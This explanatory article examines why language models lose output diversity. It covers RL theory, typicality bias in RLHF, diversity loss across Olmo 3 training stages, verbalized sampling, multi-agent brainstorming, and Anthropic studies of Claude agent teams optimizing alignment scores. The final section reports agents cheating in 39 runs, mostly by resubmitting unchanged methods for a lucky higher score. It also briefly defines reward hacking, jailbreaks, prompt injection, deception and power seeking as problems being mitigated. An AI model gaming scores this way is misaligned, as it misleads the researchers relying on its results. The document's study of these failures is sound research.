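Training can make a rare plan less likely even when it is the best one available. Suppose reminders earn 0.70 and have a probability of 0.60, transport earns 0.75 and has a probability of 0.02, and everything else earns 0.30. The average reward is about 0.55, so transport has the larger advantage, 0.20 against 0.15. But each plan's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so the push toward transport is only 0.004, compared with 0.09 for reminders. Training on exact gradients would eventually favor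 transport, once reminders had raised the average reward close to 0.70. Real training relies on samples, and by then it may hardly ever sample a transport plan.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse "inevitable" whenever training maximizes the average reward, which goes further than their theorem. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the exact gradient does not change the model. The exact gradient also keeps two plans equally likely if they earn the same reward and start with equal probabilities, although sampling noise can upset that balance while worse plans remain. The proof also uses only the gradient of the average reward. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains the average reward, but a KL penalty adds a term to the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves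 that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every reply the reference model could produce. This guarantee is weak, because that probability may be as small as one in 10²¹.

The abstract by Sinha and colleagues also differs from their theorem on the cause. According to the abstract, the log-ratio of two outcomes "evolves linearly in their reward difference", whatever the optimization algorithm. Tied outcomes would then always keep the same ratio, since their reward difference is zero. That describes a training procedure that moves each logit by aᵢ, but the updates in the theorem also include the factor pᵢ. This factor makes the probabilities of tied outcomes diverge, so the choice of algorithm does matter. A table of claims near the end of the paper states more cautiously that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

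Their experiments show that the effect can be strong. In a small grid world, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Sinha and colleagues trained a system with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each reply with others to the same request, and added a bonus for randomness. The system found both destinations early but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. They also trained a language model on puzzles with several valid solutions, this time with a KL penalty. Afterwards, the model's samples covered 16 percent of the valid solutions in a task about causal graphs, 32 percent in one about block structures and 9.5 percent in one about logical formulas. A corrected reward gave much better coverage, so the training rule clearly matters. However, Sinha and colleagues give no figures for the model before training,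 so it is unclear how much of the shortfall training caused.

### When the reward penalizes unusual answers

So far, the reward has scored familiar and unusual plans of equal quality the same. But chat assistants are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model, the reward model, that has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies. If people tend to choose the more familiar reply, the reward model learns to score familiar replies higher.

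Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency *typicality bias*. They connect it with findings from psychology that people like things they have met before and trust text that is easy to process. They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a base model, one trained only to predict text, and write the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

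where R_true is the reply's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate replies for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Both replies in a pair answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. The reply that the base model found more probable still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with a margin of 0.07 on each.

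Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β)

In the clinic's case, two equally good plans start at a ratio of 30 to 1, and the exponent changes that ratio. Without the bias, it stays at 30. If α is half of β, it becomes 30 to the power 1.5, or about 164, and if α equals β, it becomes 900. With the bias, lowering β increases the concentration even between equally useful plans. With α fixed at 0.01, the ratio is 42 at β = 0.1 and 900 at β = 0.01. The bias can also make a slightly worse reminder plan score higher than a better transport plan, as a negative weight on diversity can.

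The measured values of α cannot be used directly in this formula, because they were estimated from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Some of the measured bias may also reflect real quality, since two replies with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and a conventional reply may be easier to use. The HelpSteer result is therefore stronger evidence of a preference for typical text than of any particular amount of collapse. Collecting more ratings would not solve the problem, because it would only measure the same preference more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data in general.

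### Which training stages reduce diversity

Evidence that trained models vary less is several years old. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, credit Kirk and colleagues (2024) with the finding that RLHF makes a model's replies more alike, both when it answers one request repeatedly and across different requests. But RLHF is only one part of what developers do to a base model. Many now use three stages:

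- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example answers.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains it on pairs of replies, one of which people or another model preferred. It aims at the same optimum π* as RLHF, without a separate reward model.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

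Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity through these stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They compared a Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, an Instruct version, which answers directly, and RL-Zero versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They drew 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows average changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

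| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the example answers. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million answers by two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and reproduced their narrow range. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, then learned from a wider set of sources and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. This left more diversity for DPO to remove. An item score may still have contributed indirectly, because DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it with reinforcement learning. The versions also differ in more than their data, so the comparison suggests, but does not establish, that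 the example answers caused the loss.

Turning off the written reasoning in the Think models lowered their accuracy on hard tasks but restored almost no diversity. This indicates that the loss of diversity comes from what the models learned rather than from the format of their answers.

In other models too, much of the diversity loss can come early, but the stage that causes the most loss varies. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a model could continue its text at each step, in the older OLMo-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO cut it more,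 by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to that of the data.

The RL-Zero models had changed little in other ways, so the 93 percent of diversity they kept does not necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues, even though the developers of Olmo 3 used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, on the first try, while the base model solved 56 percent. On the same test, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37 percent of the base model's during reinforcement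 learning. The type of reward mattered too. RL-Zero models kept 99 percent of their diversity on average when the reward checked whether they had followed formatting instructions, and 88 percent when it checked whether code ran correctly.

Longer training on checkable answers can remove solutions that a model used to find. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed an 8-billion-parameter model through 2,400 steps of RLVR and tested it on competition mathematics. After this training, the model solved more problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. GX-Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B on rewards from a preference model. Its average number of distinct answers to open-ended requests went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard training method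 and to 3.88 with another, and both changes were well within the margin of error.

Some of the diversity a model loses in training consists of wrong answers. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following exact instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, so most of the lost diversity was among correct answers. On mathematics, 57 to 64 percent remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38 percent and less than 10 percent remained, so most of what disappeared was faulty code.

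No such check exists for stories. On creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63 percent of the base model's diversity, although an AI judge preferred their stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons. The Think model's stories became more varied in wording, with a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the distance between their embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

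## What happens when only the prompt asks for diversity

The clinic manager cannot retrain the model but can reword the request. The model's reply depends on the text of the request, so a plan that is rare after one wording may be common after another.

### What the model can see of its earlier proposals

In the training examples, the manager sent the same request five times. The probability of getting plans y₁ to y₅ in reply to a request *x* is then

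π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) · … · π(y₅ | x)

No factor contains an earlier plan, so the model has no way to avoid repeating one.

If the manager asks for a list of five plans in one reply, the probability becomes

π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each plan now depends on the ones already written, so the model can avoid repeating their approach, but nothing requires it to. After proposing a text-message reminder, it may plausibly propose an email reminder.

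In *verbalized sampling*, the prompt asks the model for a list of answers with a probability for each. One version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, to get less common ones. The model writes these numbers as part of its reply, so they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns to the answers.

A fourth way is to give several copies of a model different roles, such as doctor and transport planner, and let them discuss the problem. What each copy sees depends on the rules of the discussion.

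| Way of asking | Earlier proposals in view | What the model can avoid repeating |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, sent separately each time | None | Nothing |
| One request for a list | Earlier items on that list | Those items, but not items on other lists |
| A list with stated probabilities | Earlier items and their stated probabilities | The same items, and answers it would label as likely |
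| Agents with roles | Messages that the rules pass on | Ideas in those messages, but not ideas from other sessions |

### Measured gains from lists and stated probabilities

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families on open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They collected 50 answers to each request with three different prompts. The table shows the results of picking one of the 18 models at random for each request. A reward model scored the answers for quality.

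| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per reply | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two different answers per reply | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| As many answers as possible per reply | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Lists doubled the number of distinct answers, but quality fell, and it fell further towards the end of each list. Answers on lists were also much shorter, so their lower quality scores may partly reflect brevity rather than weaker ideas. Lists still scored higher on the measure that Liu and colleagues propose, which rose from 9.9 to 18.1 percent. This measure is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total.

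Newer commercial models had higher quality scores but did not produce a larger number of distinct answers. With the list prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 24 to 27 distinct answers out of 50. They wrote about seven answers per reply, so reaching 50 took seven or eight separate replies. Some of the repetition may have occurred because the models wrote each reply without seeing the others. When a manager asks for more plans in the same conversation, the model can see the earlier ones.

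Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, tested it on ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, it raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of separate requests. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as the smaller ones. But these figures come from embeddings, which respond to more than differences in ideas. The researchers also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

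| Task | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone accounts for over 90 percent of the improvement, but for stories, almost all of it came from asking for probabilities. None of the three tasks calls for a practical plan, so these results make it hard to predict which prompt would help the clinic more.

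Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference in the typical reply to each kind of request. A request for one joke typically gets a stereotyped joke, whereas a request for jokes with probabilities typically gets a spread of jokes resembling the spread in the text the model first learned from. They tested this by asking for the names of US states. When asked for single names, the model kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten trials, came close to the names' frequencies in a large collection of training text.

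They also tried the prompts on Tulu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4 percent for diversity on poems. With separate requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent. A different prompt could therefore still recover much of the variety that separate requests no longer showed.

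### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves comes from separate requests, where the model has no access to its earlier answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. The paper gives detailed results for 25 of these models, each of which answered every request 50 times, sampling each word from the most likely words that together held 90 percent of the probability.

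Jiang and colleagues measured how similar each model's 50 answers to a request were by averaging the embedding similarity of every pair. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in advertisements for iPhone cases, and two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos. The researchers then tried min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, but 61.2 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that combining models may add little diversity and that developers need to address the problem in training.

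The re-evaluation by Schaeffer and colleagues casts more doubt on the measurement than on the basic observation. As described earlier, 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs that express different ideas also score above 0.8, which explains only part of the 61.2 percent.

The comparison between models has a similar weakness, because nobody has measured what 25 varied writers would produce. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request, picked out the 50 most similar to each other, and found that about eight models had written them. That number would be one if no two models' answers overlapped, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if nothing in the answers indicated which model wrote them. Identical sentences are also hard to interpret without human answers, because people asked to complete "as busy as a …" would often write the same word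 too.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor for time in 90.2 percent of 2,150 replies from the original study and 80.5 percent of their own 750, so newer models still show strong concentration. The average similarity between replies from the same newer model was 0.805, in line with the original result. However, weaving, which the original paper named as the second main cluster, appeared in only 3.3 percent of that study's replies. Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve topics in the re-evaluation, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

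The 750 replies compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors. Most of those replies came from five of the 15 models. These rare metaphors matter for the remedy because they show that at least those five models could produce alternatives when they gave several answers in one reply.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the remedy has to come from training. They argue that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about prompts. In their test, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the replies that could be classified. A prompt can therefore reduce concentration, but the test doesn't show that it can supply more ideas, because the effective number of ideas did not change significantly. They also did not measure whether the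 reworded prompts lowered quality.

The manager can also use several models, but adding a second model without knowing its strengths helps little. Liu and colleagues found that no model gave the best set of answers to every request. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight raised their measure from 23.8 to 33.0 percent. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models overall raised it only to 25.6 percent, and lowered it slightly on a second set of questions.

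### Ten thousand proposals from groups of agents

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined whether agents with roles do better. They generated more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. In each session, multiple agents discussed a topic over several turns, and the discussion was condensed into one proposal with a title, motivation, hypothesis and method. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting. Agents could respond to ideas within their own session but could not see the other 49.

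The main measure was the Vendi score. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between the embeddings of every pair of *n* proposals. Dividing the table by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. They describe how the set is spread over independent directions, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two proposals with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At a similarity of 0.7, which is typical of different ideas about the same request, these are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is only 1.53 out of a possible 2. Fifty proposals with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would score about 5.8, even if each contained a different idea. The score is therefore better for comparing settings than for counting approaches. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more diverse, the score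 matched the majority judgment in 87 percent of cases.

Among the role assignments tested, a group of early-career researchers with no senior member had the highest Vendi score, 8.08, and a group of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. Someone assembling a doctor, an economist and a transport planner would hope for the opposite. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3, the model that had written most of the proposals.

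Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to authority and suggest that junior agents defer to senior ones. But they also found that when agents talked as equals, senior roles produced more diversity than junior ones, so seniority alone cannot be the cause. Groups without any roles or leader also clustered about as tightly as groups led by a senior expert, so a leader may contribute to the convergence but was not necessary for it in these groups.

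Two changes to how the agents communicated helped. In the *nominal group technique*, each agent writes down ideas before reading anyone else's, and this gave the most diverse start. In the other, agents talked in random subgroups each round and saw only their own subgroup's messages. Diversity recovered partway through these discussions, and agents kept criticizing each other's ideas for longer. The final step can still lose ideas, because the agent that writes the proposal reads only the last few rounds. It would never see a transport plan that came up only in the first round.

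Adding agents increased diversity very little. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of the role structures held when they mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in one group. GPT-5.1, however, stayed in a narrow range of ideas under all the roles and discussion rules they tried. o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, produced less diverse ideas when divided into subgroups, although this comparison also changed the roles. They conclude that diversity collapse comes mainly from the structure of the interaction rather than from the model. That conclusion fits their DeepSeek-V3 results better than their GPT-5.1 results. For GPT-5.1, they suggest that the model's training may be enough to cause the collapse.

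The study also covers only one kind of task. With the same roles and rules, proposals in physics and policy varied less than those in AI research. Chen and colleagues consider this appropriate where facts narrow the options, and warn that forcing diversity there could produce invented answers.

### Telling three causes apart

The manager could keep getting reminders for any of three reasons. The model may be unable to produce a workable alternative. It may be able to produce one but give it a low probability. Or it may rate reminders as best when it compares the options. Each reason calls for a different response, and the manager can't tell them apart just by making separate requests.

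Sampling more often helps only a little. An approach with a probability of 1 percent has a 39 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 separate replies, and it takes about 300 replies to raise that to 95 percent. Its absence from a short list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Three other tests are more informative:

| Test | The model lacks alternatives | It ranks them low | It rates reminders best |
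|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for plans that do not remind patients of anything | Reminders under another name, or plans that could not work | Workable plans | Workable plans |
| Show it a reminder plan and a transport plan and ask for a forecast for each | Not informative, since it may recognize a plan it could not have proposed | Similar forecasts, or a better one for transport | A clearly better forecast for reminders |
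| Add facts that make reminders a poor choice and ask again | Still reminders, or plans that could not work | Often still reminders | Usually another approach |

The first test should exclude the approach by name, because a general request for different answers may not change the approach, as happened with Jain and colleagues' mathematics problems. If several such prompts, each repeated many times, produce only reminders in another form, the model probably lacks an alternative for this problem. A plan counts as an alternative only if it would work, so someone who knows clinics has to judge the plans, since the model may fluently describe a shuttle service that would be impossible to run.

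The second test checks whether the model rarely proposes a plan because it rates that plan poorly. Suppose 97 of 100 separate replies propose reminders, but the model forecasts that reminders would prevent 70 percent of missed appointments and transport would prevent 69 percent. A one-point difference cannot justify such a lopsided set of proposals, so the likelier cause is habit or training. If the model instead forecasts 70 percent for reminders and 30 percent for transport, the proposals are consistent with its ratings. The manager should describe both plans at the same length and reverse their order in half the trials, in case the model favors longer descriptions or whichever plan comes first.

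In the third test, the new facts should not name a solution. The manager could write that patients already get two reminders, and that most of those who miss appointments live far away and have no car. If the model changes its proposal, its earlier choice depended on the circumstances. If it proposes reminders again even though its forecasts are better for transport, something other than the circumstances explains the choice. As a control, the manager can instead add an irrelevant fact of similar length, because any change to a prompt may change the reply.

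Published results suggest that the cause varies. The Tulu 3 poems and the menus of metaphors suggest that a model has alternatives but ranks them low. The model that solved fewer competition problems in 256 attempts after long reinforcement learning may have lost some solutions, or they may have become too rare to find. Both causes can also occur in one model, which might rank same-day booking low and have no workable transport plan.

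Even a clear result in the second and third tests shows only how the model rates the plans. A model trained on ratings that favor familiar text may also overestimate the results of familiar plans, so its proposals and forecasts can share the same error. The clinic can check the forecasts against its own records or against trials at similar clinics.

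## Teams of AI researchers that optimize a single number

A model's forecasts can contain the same errors as its proposals, but an agent that can run experiments doesn't have to rely on forecasts. It can test a method and use the measured score to decide what to try next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two studies of teams of such agents. In both, an agent got a score for each method it tried and nothing extra for trying a method that differed from its teammates'.

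### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, whose answers they cannot reliably check. The researchers imitated this with two small models. A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the agents had to use those labels to train a stronger model with 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

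The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy of the trained strong model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model if trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model reaches 80 percent when trained on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75 percent recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.75.

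Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took about 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own computing environment and could read and post findings on a shared forum and download its teammates' code.

The agents on this team had different starting points. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave them deliberately vague suggestions, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents received no directions and quickly settled on similar ideas. Its score rose more slowly and ended lower, though it still reached almost three times the human score.

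The entropy over the eleven method families fell quickly in the undirected team, as agents converged on a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In the directed team, it stayed higher. It started high there because the researchers had spread the agents out, but this did not guarantee that they would stay spread out, since they could read the forum and change course at any time.

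This entropy describes what the agents are doing at one moment. If all nine moved together from self-training to data filtering and then to a third family, the entropy would be zero at every step, even though the team had tried three approaches. Its maximum also falls as agents finish, from 3.17 bits for nine agents to 2.32 for five, the smallest group that Wen and colleagues included.

A more serious limitation is that each condition had only one team. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling the agents within a team. But those agents read each other's findings, so one lucky discovery could change what all nine did next, and a second pair of teams might have produced different results. The directions may also have helped through their content, since a suggestion to look inside the model is a useful hint even if every agent receives it.

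The undirected team's narrowing does look like diversity collapse, because other approaches could work. One method found a pattern inside the strong model that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and gave more weight to the weak model's labels that agreed with it. A procedure that included this method reached a PGR of 0.93. Another method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's own grouping of the texts, and reached 0.75. A third trained first on the examples the weak model was surest about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. All three results were far above the human score of 0.23.

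A second approach also mattered when the researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on new tasks. The better one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak model on code. It relied on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much poorer for code. In a trial of one top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

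In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific research ideas. This pool was also heavily skewed towards a few directions, such as self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Claude wrote these ideas before any experiments had produced PGR scores for them, so those scores cannot explain the skew. It more likely came from habits the model had already learned, and the undirected agents may have started with the same habits.

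The pool led to much lower scores than vague directions did. Besides the skew, many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted computing time. Wen and colleagues call these observations preliminary and did not check them at full scale.

### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar system to ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief, and jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a model to help with something harmful. For each behavior, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for a training method that would reduce it. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and each run lasted up to 48 hours.

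The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80, 80 and 5 percent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55 percent but a geometric mean of 32 percent, so the score discourages methods that work on only some benchmarks. When the researchers scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap there, but it closed 2 percent on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12 percent on a third.

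The geometric mean combines one method's results on different tests but does not compare the method with other methods, so it is still an item score. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The share of the gap that the best method closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the agents' 1,601 proposed methods by main training procedure. For most problems, one procedure dominated. The procedures included preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does, and self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own output, here produced under conditions that make it behave well.

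| Problem | Most common training procedure | Share of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Preference optimization | 100% |
| Sycophancy | Self-distillation | 98% |
| Privacy violation | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% |
| Power seeking | Preference optimization | 95% |
| Prompt injection | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% |
| Deception | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% |
| Hallucination | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% |
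| Social bias | Preference optimization | 61% |
| Jailbreaks | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% |

Pooling the problems would hide most of this concentration. Of all 1,601 methods, 56 percent use supervised fine-tuning, 28 percent use preference optimization and 14 percent use self-distillation, so the effective number of approaches is about 2.8. For sycophancy alone, it is about 1.1. Nearly all the self-distillation methods came from the sycophancy team.

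The shares in the table add up methods from different times, so the methods for the bottom two problems, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, may seem more varied than they were at any one time. On both problems, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once it performed better. They did not simply repeat their first idea. The switch is also consistent with an item score, which gives a team a reason to replace one dominant approach with a better one but no reason to keep both.

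A finer classification shows less uniformity. Claude sorted the methods for each problem into seven to ten families from the research literature, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these families within a moving window of 41 methods. The average entropy over the ten runs stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly. Most teams settled on one family partway through, but the teams working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. All 44 reward-hacking methods used preference optimization, so that team must have varied other parts of its methods.

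It is hard to tell from these runs whether exploring widely improved performance. According to the study's main text, breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance. According to an appendix, the exploratory phase was the productive one. On average, the score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. This timing doesn't show that diversity produced the early gains, because diversity barely changed during the runs and early gains are often the easiest.

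On sycophancy, there is some evidence that the agents converged for a good reason. In separate runs, the researchers restricted which training procedures the agents could use. With only plain supervised fine-tuning, the best methods closed 4.5 to 6.0 percent of the gap. Adding one form of self-distillation raised the best result to 18.7 percent, compared with 26.4 percent with no restriction. Self-distillation therefore seems to have worked much better than plain fine-tuning on this problem, though each result comes from one run. No run focused on preference optimization, so the runs do not show how well it would have worked.

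### How one result shapes the next proposal

In the August study, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a survey of known methods for the research agents to share. Before each proposal, a research agent read the survey and a leaderboard that ranked all methods by score. It then searched the web, ranked a few candidates and tried its first choice. The result and code went to the leaderboard and a forum so that teammates could build on them. Each new attempt started with a fresh session and a file of notes, so the agent read the leaderboard again each time.

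A leaderboard can favor the more common approach even if no approach is better. Suppose a team of five agents has tried four versions of self-training and one of data filtering, and chance alone determines the scores. Each version is equally likely to come first, so self-training leads with probability 4/5. If it does, and each agent then tries a new variant of the leader, nine of the ten methods are self-training. Data filtering can then take first place only if an agent tries it again, and one new version would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating the ten earlier methods.

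Tuning adds to this advantage. If the clinic has revised its reminders ten times but tried only one transport plan, it is comparing a refined method with a first attempt. The transport plan may lose because the van came at the wrong hour, but the leaderboard would record only the low score. An agent can investigate why a method failed, but it has less to gain from doing so when it can copy a well-tuned one.

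Scores vary randomly and the leaderboard keeps the best result, so agents have a reason to submit the same method again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance.

In the study of 10,000 research proposals described earlier, Chen and colleagues treat each proposal as the outcome of a group of agents' shared history rather than as an independent sample. The same applies to the 150 or more methods of a typical team in the August study. If 98 percent of them use one procedure, that is much weaker evidence for the procedure than if 98 percent of 150 isolated researchers had chosen it.

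Sharing may still raise the score. In tests on sycophancy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed parts of the system and compared the best results after 150 methods:

| Internet | Literature survey | Forum and leaderboard | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

Each row is a single run, and the researchers report that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these gaps. They also give no diversity figures for these runs. The test therefore cannot show whether the forum or the survey made the agents converge.

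Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. Anthropic similarly reports that the agents mostly settled on methods that researchers already favored and then improved them. For sycophancy, nearly all the agents used one published technique. Human experts can converge in the same way. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, and both cited the same earlier paper. Taking away the survey might not remove the literature's influence, because Claude had probably learned about much of it in training.

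### Different starting points and unusual methods

To test whether human guidance helps, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. They gave each of 30 new runs one idea and compared these with 30 unguided runs on the same problems. The guided agents had to implement their idea faithfully before improving it, but could abandon it if another approach was clearly better. The two groups reached similar scores.

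A further test on jailbreaks examined diversity directly. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured entropy (at most 3 bits) over a moving window of eleven methods.

| Stage | One shared idea | Five different ideas |
|---|---|---|
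| Start of the run | 1.5 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Second half | About 0.4 bits | About 0.4 bits |

The teams with five ideas started with an effective number of about 3.7 approaches instead of 2.8, but both kinds of team ended with about 1.3 (0.4 bits). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. Unguided teams also ended near 0.4 bits. They had the highest average final score, though the differences between the three kinds of team were within the margin of error.

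Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried to make the agents propose less obvious methods. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web and rated each proposal's surprise from 1 to 100, based on how likely a researcher would have been to think of it. Only proposals rated above 60 could go on to training. A rejected proposal counted as one attempt, and the agent could submit again as often as it liked.

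This filter changes which methods enter the search without changing how the evaluator scores them. If R(y) is the score of method *y* and s(y) is its surprise rating, the alternatives are:

- No filter: maximize R(y) over all permitted methods.
- Novelty filter: maximize R(y) over permitted methods with s(y) > 60.
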